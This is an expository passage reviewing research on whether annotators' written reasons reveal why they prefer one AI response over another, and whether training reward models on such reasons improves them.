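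In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons first, while others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the choices of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, and that rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike. This second effect might help explain why the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* favoured the better document less often when they scored documents against a detailed rubric.

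The jam result has some weaknesses. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions, so they may have forgotten or mixed up some tastes. In an early version, five students explained each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings matched the experts' more closely, but five people are too few to be conclusive. Students' reasons also agreed closely with their own ratings, so they seem to have known what those ratings were based on.

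Experts' preferences are also an odd standard for what someone likes, because a student who prefers a sweeter jam than the experts do hasn't made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that thinking about reasons might make people's attitudes better informed and less impulsive, but they believe people often form satisfactory preferences without doing so.

Exact replications of the jam study seem to be rare. *Thinking too much or too little* (Tordesillas and Chaiken, 1999) re-examined why the effect occurs, using college courses and a modified procedure. The bolder claim that people make better complex decisions after a distraction than after careful thought is poorly supported. According to The MIT Press Reader, an experiment with almost 400 people found that about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated. So there is little reason to think that deliberation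 generally makes choices worse, but people who state their reasons could still give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words.

Wu's participants wrote their justifications after choosing, so explaining a choice could not change the label for that pair, though it might have affected the next one. Annotators who expect to defend their choices may favour a response with an extra fact over one with a better tone, because the fact is easier to mention. A developer could test this by randomly assigning annotators to explain before choosing, after choosing or not at all. If the groups choose differently, repeating the comparisons a few weeks later would show which group most often makes the same choices again.

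### Asking during the task

In most of these experiments, people explained their choices after making them. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report their thoughts more reliably during a task than afterwards. Someone thinking aloud only has to say what is already on their mind, whereas someone explaining a past choice has to remember it and may fill the gaps with guesses. An annotator might say "this one is very long" or "that date looks wrong" while reading, and the developer could use those remarks to work out what had mattered.

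This is compatible with much of what Nisbett and Wilson found. They limit their conclusion to questions asked seconds or minutes after a response, and accept that people might do better if researchers interrupted them mid-decision or trained them to observe their own thinking.

McLaren, Dunn and colleagues warn in *Why decision making may not require awareness* that reporting during a task may lead people to decide more deliberately than they otherwise would. Newell and Shanks cite a study in which questions during the task made no difference to performance, but McLaren and colleagues reply that people can reach the same level of performance in different ways. Annotation often has no correct answer against which to measure performance, so a developer would have to check whether thinking aloud changes people's choices.

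Thinking aloud also can't reveal influences the annotator doesn't notice. Someone who believes an answer because of its confident tone may say only that it "seems right".

### Recording how annotators read

Another approach is to record what annotators do while deciding. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built an interface that blurs all the text except where the annotator points the mouse. They had 300 people judge ten pairs each, so each of the 1,000 pairs was judged three times. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of the same Anthropic dataset that Wu used. After each choice, annotators picked a reason, such as "More Accurate" or "More Concise", from a short list.

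Annotators often decided without reading everything. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and more in the response they rejected. They re-read something in 54% of cases. They returned to the response they eventually chose 38% of the time and to the rejected one 25% of the time. When they re-read anything, they usually finished with the response they chose. They may have been checking a decision they had already made. If so, any reasons they gave could come more from this last look than from whatever first swayed them.

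The researchers then tested whether reading behaviour was related to agreement between annotators. Annotators who agreed with each other re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth more between the two responses, perhaps because they were undecided. Those who disagreed also read slightly more slowly (338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315) and moved between the prompt and the responses slightly more often (2.56 times, against 2.42). Neither the share of the text they read nor the reason they picked from the list was significantly related to agreement, though the result for the reason was close to the usual threshold (p = 0.055).

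These differences are too small to show which individual labels are reliable. Annotators varied so much that there is only about a 54% chance that someone who disagreed would have moved between sections more often than someone who agreed. The pairs themselves may also explain the differences, since a close call could make people both hesitate and disagree. Pointing a mouse at each word is also an unnatural way to read, and some people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

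Reading data can at least cast doubt on some explanations. If an annotator calls a response more accurate but never uncovered the sentence containing its worst error, they can't have taken that error into account. Long pauses on a sentence are harder to interpret. In one pair, a user wanted ideas for flavouring beef patties, and one response mentioned that mayonnaise is "used as a weapon". An annotator spent a long time on that phrase and then chose that response. The mouse data can't show whether the annotator found the phrase funny, tried to make sense of it or chose the response in spite of it.

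## What do written reasons add to the choice?

A developer can learn something even from unreliable written reasons, because a choice alone often fits several motives equally well. Suppose an annotator prefers a short, accurate response to a long one that gets a date wrong. The annotator may value brevity or accuracy, and either would lead to this choice. A developer who starts out thinking the two equally likely therefore learns nothing from the choice about which one motivated it.

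Now suppose the annotator adds, "the other got the date wrong". The developer estimates that someone who values accuracy would write this 80% of the time, and someone who values brevity 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(accuracy, given the reason) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.89

The result depends on how much more likely an annotator is to give the reason if they hold one value rather than the other. Here the ratio is eight to one. Made-up reasons lower it. Someone who chose the response for its brevity may notice the date only when asked to explain, and mention it because it sounds like a better reason. If five in seven annotators made up their reasons, and 45% of those reasons mentioned the date, the probabilities would become 0.55 and 0.35. The ratio would fall to 1.6, and the developer could be only 61% confident that the annotator values accuracy.

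Reasons can therefore be worth collecting even if most people make them up. Four such reasons from one annotator, each about a different pair, would raise the 61% to 86% if they were independent. An annotator who always mentions accuracy because it sounds respectable would not be giving independent reasons.

The developer could also tell the two values apart without asking for reasons, by offering a short response with a mistake and a long accurate one. If 90% of people who value accuracy and 20% of those who value brevity choose the long one, that choice raises the probability that a person values accuracy from 50% to 82%. This avoids made-up explanations, but it only works for values the developer has already thought of. When people write their reasons, they can mention something the developer did not expect.

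### What annotators write

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets include a short justification with each annotator's rating. The instructions for the newer dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), left little room for personal views. Justifications had to be 10 to 50 words long and begin with a set phrase, such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2". Annotators had to avoid lists, vague statements and phrases like "I think that".

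The instructions also told annotators to rank responses by overall helpfulness first, then by correctness and clarity. In an example about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament, annotators should prefer a response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong over one that names the wrong team but gets the other details right. A justification that points out that a response named the wrong team may therefore show only that the annotator followed the instructions. Such a justification is useful to a developer who wants labels to apply the designers' judgement to more responses, but less useful to one who wants to know what annotators value.

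To see what people wrote about, Wang and colleagues counted justifications that contained certain keywords:

| Quality | Examples of keywords | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | accurate, wrong, missing | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | clear, relevant, confusing | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Length | concise, detailed, verbose | 46.5% | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | useful, instruction | 39.2% | 16.5% |
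| Complexity | simple, depth | 17.1% | 9.2% |

HelpSteer2's justifications averaged 483 characters, compared with 215 in HelpSteer3, because its instructions did not limit annotators to a sentence or two. The extra length probably does not mean that HelpSteer2's annotators cared more about all five qualities. In a justification as short as HelpSteer3's, not mentioning accuracy is only weak evidence that accuracy did not matter to the annotator.

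Wang and colleagues describe the keyword method as precise but likely to miss many relevant justifications. It may be less precise than they suggest, because "understand" counts as a keyword for correctness, so a response praised as "easy to understand" would count as correct. Nearly a third of HelpSteer3's justifications mention length, although the guidelines say that length should seldom affect the ranking directly. Annotators may have followed their own tastes, though some may have used "detailed" to mean "complete".

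Meta's Community Alignment dataset is a better source for personal values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues told annotators to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. The dataset includes explanations for individual choices. For example, one annotator preferred a response for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". PRISM's participants generally commented after a whole conversation, so their reasons are harder to match to specific choices.

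Annotators wrote all their explanations in English so that the company managing them could check the writing, although 66% of the comparisons are in other languages. Many people therefore had to write in a second language, and may have left out what was hard to express. During training, auditors rated a sample of explanations as high, medium or low quality. Each group of about 500 annotators could start the main task only when at least 85% of its explanations were rated medium or high. The project also removed people who kept writing poor explanations, copied text or seemed to be using AI. These checks probably made the explanations more detailed, but not necessarily more truthful.

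For some prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can also compare the reasons of people who made the same choice. Two parents might choose the same response about child development, one for its reassuring tone and the other for its advice. Their labels would be identical, but they may disagree when one response is more reassuring and another gives better advice.

### A cause that people seldom mention

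A study of AI answers to political questions suggests that people's written reasons can leave out something important. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 7,434 people in the United States for *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Each participant read four AI answers on contested issues such as abortion and gun control, rated them, and wrote at least 60 characters about what they liked or disliked. Some answers argued for one side, some gave a paragraph to each side, and the rest were five models' default answers. Participants rated each answer on its own, so the ratings are not preference labels, but people were explaining the same kind of judgement.

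The researchers focused on comments from people who had rated an answer very favourably (37% of cases) or very unfavourably (8%). GPT-5 read samples of 200 comments and suggested common reasons, which the researchers edited into 25 reasons for liking an answer and 22 for disliking one. A smaller model then checked each comment against the relevant list. It did not see the answer, so that it would pick only reasons the participant had given. These are some of the reasons it found in favourable comments:

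| Reason for liking the answer | Default answers | One-sided answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and concise | 82% | 87% | 72% |
| Respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Presents both sides fairly | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Agrees with the participant | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Takes a reasoned position | 20% | 26% | 9% |

On a scale from 0 to 1, participants rated one-sided answers about 0.75 on average when the answers supported their side and less than 0.50 when they supported the other side. Both groups read the same texts, so clear writing alone can't explain the gap. Yet only 36% of the favourable comments mentioned agreement, while 87% mentioned clarity. Participants may have taken their agreement for granted, or found arguments clearer when they already believed the conclusion. A developer who only counted the stated reasons would underestimate how much agreement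 affects ratings.

The percentages may be too high. For default answers, the shares for all 25 reasons add up to 492%, or almost five reasons per favourable comment, although a comment could be as short as a sentence. The model probably counted some reasons that participants only hinted at.

The comments are still useful for interpreting low ratings. When people disliked a balanced answer, 20% of their comments criticised its clarity and 10% complained of false balance. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". A developer could fix unclear writing without changing the answer's content, but clearer writing wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the answer shouldn't be balanced.

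### From the public's reasons to OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has used people's reasons to revise its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August, *Collective alignment* presented the results of a survey of about the same size.

The participants lived in 19 countries, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably want different answers. For each prompt they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, rated some ready-made criteria for a good response and wrote criteria of their own. They had to be able to read English but could write their explanations in their native language.

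OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, then compared its rankings with those of the participants, who did not read the Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, while disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate people's agreement with the Spec, because OpenAI had trained the model on data related to human preferences. Where the Spec is vague, the model may have ranked responses by what people tend to like.

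OpenAI then tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a model suggested changes based on participants' rankings and explanations, and kept those that brought the ranking model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted changes from the same material, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported each change, contradicted it or didn't address it. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But no researcher could read the explanations of a much larger group so closely.

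Some proposals clarified ambiguous wording, and others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest as unworkable or wrong in principle. It was cautious partly because participants had judged individual conversations without weighing the effects of a general rule. Someone might accept a chatbot writing one persuasive political message but object to it writing millions aimed at particular voters.

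OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. This is a serious gap because a comment on one conversation can support several rules. Someone who calls a response to a question about vaccines too dismissive might want more respect for people with doubts, more evidence, or more weight given to the doubts themselves. OpenAI acknowledges that it can only be sure what participants meant by going back and asking them.

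### Criteria with ratings

In January 2026, OpenAI released the criteria from the same survey in a form that can be used to score responses. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe how they collected the criteria. After ranking the four responses to a prompt, participants saw six criteria and rated each from –10 to +10. A positive rating meant that a response should do what the criterion described, and a negative rating meant it should avoid doing so. Ratings further from zero meant the participant cared more. Participants also rated any criteria they added themselves, which nobody else saw.

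Language models then removed unusable entries, such as "Yes" or "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, or around 15 per prompt. The researchers published these as CoVal-full, along with a shorter version called CoVal-core, which they made using a language model and human review. This involved rewording criteria so that meeting them always counted in a response's favour, merging those that made the same point, and keeping up to four of the highest-rated criteria that were compatible with each other.

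One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. In CoVal-full, one criterion is that the response should "avoid adding moral or religious commentary" unless the user wants it, while another is that it should include "relevant Islamic context". The rankings alone would not have shown this conflict, since people who ranked a response without religious context first might have liked its evidence or style. CoVal-core, the shorter version, keeps neither criterion, so a developer who uses only that version won't see the conflict either.

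The scoring rule for CoVal-full gives a response points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of people who rated the criterion)^(1/4)

The researchers add up the points and divide by the highest achievable total. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average is worth 10 points, because the average is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 is also worth 10 points, so one participant's strong view can count as much as moderate support from 16 people. CoVal-core instead uses the share of criteria that a response meets.

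### How well do the criteria predict choices?

To test the scores, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones to rank three responses to each of 140 of the prompts. The first was the original favourite. For the second, a language model revised the favourite to meet up to three additional criteria. For the third, the model revised the favourite the same number of times to make it generally clearer and more helpful.

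When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scored one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's overall order better, matching it on 75% of pairs for CoVal-full and 76% for CoVal-core. Guessing would give 50% on both measures.

The scores predicted individual choices less well partly because people disagree with each other. Hitzig and colleagues mark the rate of agreement between participants on a chart without stating it, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Suppose that in every pair, a share p of participants prefers the more popular response. If the scores favour the more popular response 75% of the time, they will match an individual's choice with probability

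0.75p + 0.25(1 – p)

If this equals 61%, then p is 72% and two participants chosen at random would agree about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). On this estimate, the scores predict a person's choice about as well as another participant's choice would. Even a score that always favoured the more popular response would be right only 72% of the time. The true figures could differ, because some pairs divide people more than others and the scores probably make most of their mistakes on the more divisive pairs.

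The match with the group's order is lower on the original responses, at 61% for CoVal-full and 58% for CoVal-core. One would expect it to be higher, because the people who wrote and rated these criteria had just ranked the same responses. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two tests are hard to compare, since the original responses also differed in other ways. But the higher match came from a test in which a model had written one of the three responses to meet the criteria. If participants generally preferred revised answers, for instance because they were fuller, the scores would have matched the group's order well even if the criteria had nothing to do with that preference. The fairest test is how often people preferred the revision based on the criteria to the general one, because both went through the same number of revisions.

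A rubric makes it easier to see what a score depends on. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". GPT-5-Thinking scored higher than GPT-5-Chat because it met two more criteria by encouraging the parent to express unconditional love and providing a short script. A developer who thinks either criterion is inappropriate can remove it and recalculate the scores, which is impossible with the single number an ordinary reward model produces.

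The same example shows how much the result depends on the people and models that select and apply the criteria. Another of its four criteria is that the response should have a neutral tone without personal opinions, and the last is that it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many people would consider these incompatible, although CoVal-core is meant to leave out conflicting criteria. Both models got credit for meeting both, but GPT-5-Chat's answer leaves blanks for the family's own beliefs and does not clearly affirm anything about the moral status of same-sex relationships.

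Hitzig and colleagues list several other limitations. The participants and prompts are not representative, and some people can express their wishes better than others. The ready-made criteria may have influenced what participants thought about, which is a particular concern if people construct their preferences while answering. A model trained to maximise the scores might learn to write long answers that meet the criteria only superficially. Hitzig and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be "no single stable target to predict" where people are divided. They recommend using the criteria mainly for research and for diagnosing a model's behaviour.

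### Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

When two annotators disagree, their reasons may show whether one of them made a mistake. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for checking this, using a task in which people decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators, mostly graduate students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They could give an item more than one label but had to explain each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 explanations.

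At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label. The researchers count a label as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation. If at least one of them still accepts their own explanation, the label remains, even if it conflicts with someone else's label.

In one item, annotators read that newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece" and judged whether it follows that they can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text doesn't say either way, because it gives no maximum price. A third answered that it does follow, but a month later rejected their own explanation, as did everyone else. The fourth answered that the statement contradicts the text, because "The context says 5 or 6 cents, not $5". This annotator also later rejected their own explanation,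 but two of the others accepted it. Under the researchers' rule, which relies on annotators' judgments of their own explanations, both of these labels are errors. A rule based on the other annotators' judgments would have kept the contradiction label.

Annotators stood by 88.6% of their explanations. Of the 878 different labels given to the 500 items, 129 (14.7%) were errors by the researchers' definition. Removing the explanations that annotators rejected on rereading their own work raised agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only explanations that most colleagues accepted raised it to 0.69, but some of that increase is automatic, because deleting labels that other people reject necessarily leaves more agreement. The rise to 0.50 is more informative because the annotators were withdrawing their own labels. After those withdrawals, items still had an average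 of 1.5 labels each, so much of the original disagreement remained.

Annotators saw their colleagues' explanations while reviewing their own, so some may have withdrawn a label because they found a better argument or gave way to the majority, rather than to admit a mistake. The researchers could have separated these possibilities by having annotators review their own explanations alone first, and again after reading the others.

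Reading explanations also added less than one might expect to what a simple count of votes would show. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested how many errors various methods could find among the 100 labels that each considered most suspicious:

| Method | Errors among the 100 most suspicious labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | about 15 |
| GPT-3.5, reading the explanations | 21 |
| Number of the four annotators who gave the label | 42 |
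| GPT-4, reading the explanations | 46 |
| Colleagues' judgements of the explanations | 47 |

Judging the explanations found only five more errors than counting how many annotators chose each label. GPT-4 did about as well as the annotators' colleagues on this measure, but worse when the researchers considered its whole ranking. GPT-3.5's result shows that explanations do not help much if the reader can't judge them well.

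*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, argues that the explanations capture annotators' reasoning at the time rather than rationalisations after the fact. Writing an explanation immediately after choosing does not guarantee this. Wu's participants also did so, and some still praised a response they had rejected.

The method could also work for preference labels, at least for some disagreements. Suppose two annotators compare responses to the question about the capital of France. One prefers the longer response "because it adds useful history", and the other prefers "Paris." because "the user asked only for the name". Colleagues could accept both reasons, whichever response they would choose themselves. If someone rejected the longer response because "the capital is Lyon", colleagues would call that a mistake, and the annotator would probably withdraw it.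 Written reasons can also show that two people read the instructions differently.

Mistakes would be harder to find in matters of taste, because almost any preference for a longer, warmer or more formal answer makes sense as a reason. An annotator who clicked the wrong response by accident could write a plausible reason for it, and colleagues would accept that reason. An annotator swayed by a confident tone might sincerely say that the response seemed more accurate. To catch that error, a colleague would have to check the facts, not just whether the explanation made sense.

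## Does training on written reasons improve a model?

Developers can test whether adding written reasons to the training data improves a model without knowing whether each reason is true. In most published comparisons, models trained with reasons do better than models trained on labels alone. But the improvement may have little to do with why people made their choices, because adding reasons can also give the model more text to learn from, bring in another model's knowledge or keep the model from fitting quirks in the labels.

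### Learning the reason along with the choice

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add reasons to direct preference optimisation. As usual with this method, the language model learns to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. It also learns to write an explanation when it sees the prompt, both responses and the label. For a given prompt,

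P(choice and reason) = P(choice) × P(reason, given the choice)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, with a weight γ on the second part:

penalty = –log P(choice) – γ × log P(reason, given the choice)

P(choice) comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 80%, the first part of the penalty is 0.22. If the reason has 30 words and the model gives each word a probability of 50%, the second part is 20.8 before weighting. Whether the model mainly learns to choose or to explain therefore depends largely on the weight γ.

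Just and colleagues measure how informative a reason is by how much it reduces uncertainty about which response won. They distinguish reasons that remove all, some or none of that uncertainty. Suppose the responses alone make either one equally likely to have won, which is one bit of uncertainty. A reason that always points to the real winner removes the whole bit, one that points to it 80% of the time removes 0.28 bits, and one that is right half the time removes nothing. If the responses already make the winner 95% certain, even a perfect reason removes only 0.29 bits, so reasons should help most when the winner is hard to predict from the responses alone.

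By this measure, "the first response is better" is a perfect reason, although it repeats the label without giving a motive. The analysis concludes that reasons can reduce the number of examples needed, but it assumes a model that reads the reason and then predicts the choice, while the actual model sees the choice and learns to write the reason.

The experiments used up to 12,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o as the judge. On Orca, a small model trained on labels alone levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the original model after 9,000 comparisons. When reasons were added, it reached 60% after 3,000 comparisons and eventually passed 66%. This result is the basis for the claim that training with reasons can require as little as a third of the data. With equal amounts of data, adding reasons raised the win rate by 8–9%.

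Part of the gain may come from shorter answers. The label-only model's answers on Orca were more than five times as long as those of the model trained with reasons, even though the chosen responses in the dataset were on average shorter than the rejected ones. Conciseness was often given as a reason for preferring a response, which may have corrected this training method's known tendency to produce long answers.

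The content of the reasons clearly matters. A model trained on reasons shuffled between comparisons won less than 1% of the time against one trained on the original reasons, and a model trained on reasons with their meaning reversed won 10% of the time. But these tests mainly show that bad reasons do harm. Training also worked with less data when the reasons were general, such as clarity or directness, than when they gave details about the particular responses.

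These results can't show why a person chose one response over another, because language models wrote the reasons afterwards. In the main experiments, the model being trained wrote them itself. UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4's ratings, so they don't reflect a human's motives.

### Preserving the mix of inferred reasons

*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses inferred reasons to address a different problem, which can arise when developers train a model in rounds. In each round, the model writes new responses, an automatic judge rates them, and developers train the model on the results. If the judge slightly favours one quality, such as thoroughness, each round can strengthen that quality at the expense of others.

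Movva and colleagues looked for the features behind existing labels to describe the data, but Kim and colleagues used such features in training. They had GPT-4o guess which qualities had led to each of 10,000 UltraFeedback labels, choosing one in each of five areas, such as style and tone. A small classifier then assigned qualities to new prompts, and the researchers adjusted the assignments to match the original proportions. If conciseness explained 30% of the original labels, they would instruct the model to be concise for 30% of new prompts.

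After four rounds, the model won 15.2% of comparisons with GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test that adjusts for answer length. Models trained with two standard methods won 13.1% and 14.2%. Models trained with two methods that correct directly for length won 12.2% and 13.1%, so shorter answers alone do not explain the new method's advantage.

The inferred reasons don't fully explain the result either. To get varied responses, the researchers wrote two different instructions for each prompt and made them more alike in later rounds. Without these steps, preserving the mix of qualities gave a win rate of 10.8%, lower than either standard method. UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4, so the method preserves one model's account of another model's preferences.

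*RationalRewards* (2026) reports a similar approach for judging generated images. A larger model wrote reasons for 80,000 existing comparisons, and about 72% of the reasons passed a check for whether they predicted the recorded choice. The resulting reward models needed 10–20 times less data, which the paper attributes to the larger model's existing knowledge. That is useful to a developer, but it means the reasons added the larger model's knowledge of images rather than the annotators' own thinking.

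### Asking people which features mattered

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people describe what mattered to them. In their main task, people choose between mushrooms that differ in six features, including colour, shape and weight. The method adds two things to the usual choice. First, people say which mushroom they prefer on each feature, and the reward model learns from these answers as well:

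penalty = (1 – β) × penalty for the overall choice + β × penalty for the feature choices

The researchers set β to 0.5, which gives both parts equal weight.

Second, people describe which features mattered, and the researchers assume that the others did not. If someone prefers a green, lightweight mushroom to a red, heavy one and mentions only colour, they should also prefer a green, heavy one to a red, lightweight one. The researchers add this swapped comparison to the data with the same label.

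This explains why the gain is largest when few features matter. If only one of the six matters, each of the other five can be swapped or left alone, which gives 2⁵ = 32 comparisons from a single answer, provided the mushrooms differ on all five. If three matter, there are eight comparisons, and if all six matter, there is only the original. The swapped comparisons also train the model to ignore irrelevant features, because the original choice alone doesn't show whether colour or weight was decisive. In simulations, the model learned faster with the full method than with ordinary comparisons whether one, three or six features mattered, but the advantage was greatest when few did.

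The method depends on people mentioning everything that matters. Stray and colleagues' study of political answers suggests that people often don't, since agreement strongly affected ratings but most favourable comments didn't mention it. Suppose someone prefers a clear answer that supports their side to a confusing one that opposes it, and mentions only clarity. The swap would label them as preferring a clear answer that opposes their side to a confusing one that supports it, which might be wrong. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that textual features such as toxicity can be hard to swap.

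Their experiment with 36 people does not test this assumption about people's own preferences. Participants learned to calculate how tasty each mushroom was under an assigned rule, then used such rules to answer 30 questions. The researchers had given them the correct reason. The results confirm that people can describe a rule they have just applied, which is much easier than working out why they preferred one chatbot's answer.

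In the experiment, people who described the important features also did not take significantly longer than people who made plain comparisons. But another group, which answered the feature questions without giving descriptions, did take longer. It would be surprising if adding a task saved time, and with 12 people per group, the difference may be due to chance.

### The same gain without reasons

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison that most of this research lacks, though its experiment used a simulated off-road robot, not text. For each of 350 pairs of routes, a person chose the better route and selected one or more reasons from a list, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". A small neural network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The researchers then trained the robot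 on a mixture of its ordinary task reward and the network's predicted human reward.

They also tried regularisation, which means restricting a model to stop it from fitting accidental patterns in the data. In this case, they penalised the network for giving very large rewards or for changing the reward suddenly from one step to the next. Three annotators then compared the robots' routes without knowing which training method had produced them. These are the average shares of comparisons in which they preferred each robot's route, for two weights on the human reward:

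| What the reward network learned from | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 65.4% | 66.6% |
| Choices with regularisation | 68.3% | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons with regularisation | 67.2% | 80.0% |

Regularisation did at least as well as training on reasons, although it contains no information about why anyone chose a route, and adding reasons to it brought no further improvement. This makes reasons look less valuable than the first two rows suggest. Most likely, having to predict the reasons restrained the network in much the same way as regularisation did. With only about 315 comparisons to learn from, the network could easily have fitted chance patterns in the data.

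The reasons may still have had a small effect of their own. With regularisation, adding them kept the robot slightly further from obstacles at both weights, which fits the "safe clearance" tag. The difference was within the variation between runs at the lower weight (1.99 compared with 1.80) but larger than that variation at the higher one (2.18 compared with 2.05). Three annotators are too few to rule out a modest benefit. Shuffling the reasons between comparisons would test this more directly. If shuffled reasons worked just as well, the network could not have been learning from their content.

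Other studies have the same problem. Before crediting the content of the reasons, researchers should show that a model trained on labels and reasons outperforms the best label-only model, including one with suitable regularisation. Just and colleagues found that training on shuffled reasons greatly hurt performance, so extra text alone can't explain their gain. But they might have got much of the same gain by penalising long answers.

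### Training reward models on reasons that annotators wrote

Several recent studies train models on the written justifications in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. Most use generative reward models, which write a critique of two responses before picking one. Developers usually reward such a model when its pick matches the label. But with only two options, the model will often pick the right response even if its critique is wrong.

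To discourage this, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, give the reward model a bonus only when it picks the right response and its critique makes the same main points as the annotator's. Two small models trained this way predicted choices in held-out HelpSteer3 data better than the same models trained on labels alone.

The paper also reports that 20–30% of correct picks by leading models came with flawed critiques. "Flawed" mostly means that the critique did not resemble the annotator's. A critique that gave a different but valid reason for the same pick could therefore count as flawed, while one that repeated an annotator's made-up reason would count as sound.

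*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares reasons more strictly. GPT-5 splits each annotator's justification into separate points, and another model checks how many of them appear in the reward model's reasons. In one example, a user asked for advertisements of up to 100 characters for something called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the same response as the annotator. But o3's reasons included three of the annotator's four points, including that the other response broke the limit, while o3-mini's included none and praised the use of emojis.

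The researchers multiplied the reward for a correct pick by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the annotator's, so a correct pick earned little if the reasons matched poorly. Compared with otherwise identical training on labels alone, this raised the average score across two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for one model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. They then used the larger reward model to train a language model, which scored 69.1% on creative writing prompts, compared with 62.0% after training with the label-only reward model. On other difficult prompts, the gain was two points, within the margin of error.

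These results are good evidence that human-written reasons can improve a model, but the improvement may not come from learning what annotators value. During training, both reward models matched the labels about equally often. The model trained with reasons did better on benchmarks that mostly test whether responses are correct. HelpSteer3's instructions told annotators to put helpfulness and correctness first, and GPT-5 removed generic subjective statements from their justifications. The model may therefore have learned to check facts and constraints more carefully. The model trained without reasons wrote vaguer critiques. The share of its points that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, whereas that share fell to almost zero when the model was rewarded for matching the annotators' reasons.

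The model's improvement at matching annotators' reasons did not transfer well. On HelpSteer3, its score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.37. On creative writing judged by other annotators, it rose only from 0.24 to 0.25, though label-only training reduced it to 0.17. Even the best existing models scored only about 0.4 on HelpSteer3, which is hard to interpret without knowing how often two annotators who make the same choice give the same reasons.

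In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn longer HelpSteer3 comments on individual responses into about 1.2 million yes/no judgements, such as whether a response is clear. They kept only about 100,000, mainly by requiring all the annotators of a response to mention a similar quality. This guards against eccentric judgements, but it also removes concerns that only one person had, and a developer would need those concerns to learn how people's values differ.

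The resulting reward model scored 76.3% on JudgeBench, a test of difficult reasoning, compared with 68.9% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on similar data. However, the researchers also told it which quality to judge in each part of the test. When they told it to judge accuracy throughout, its score fell to 70.9%, so most of the gain on this benchmark came from matching the quality to each part. Being able to do this is a practical advantage of separating the reasons, but someone has to choose the right quality.

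Since few datasets contain human reasons, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, try to extend a small number of them to other data. They use 12,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 comparisons with labels only. A helper model learns from the human critiques which points a good critique should cover, then writes a similar checklist for each comparison. It scores a critique as follows:

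score = 2 × correct points / (2 × correct points + missing points + 2 × incorrect points)

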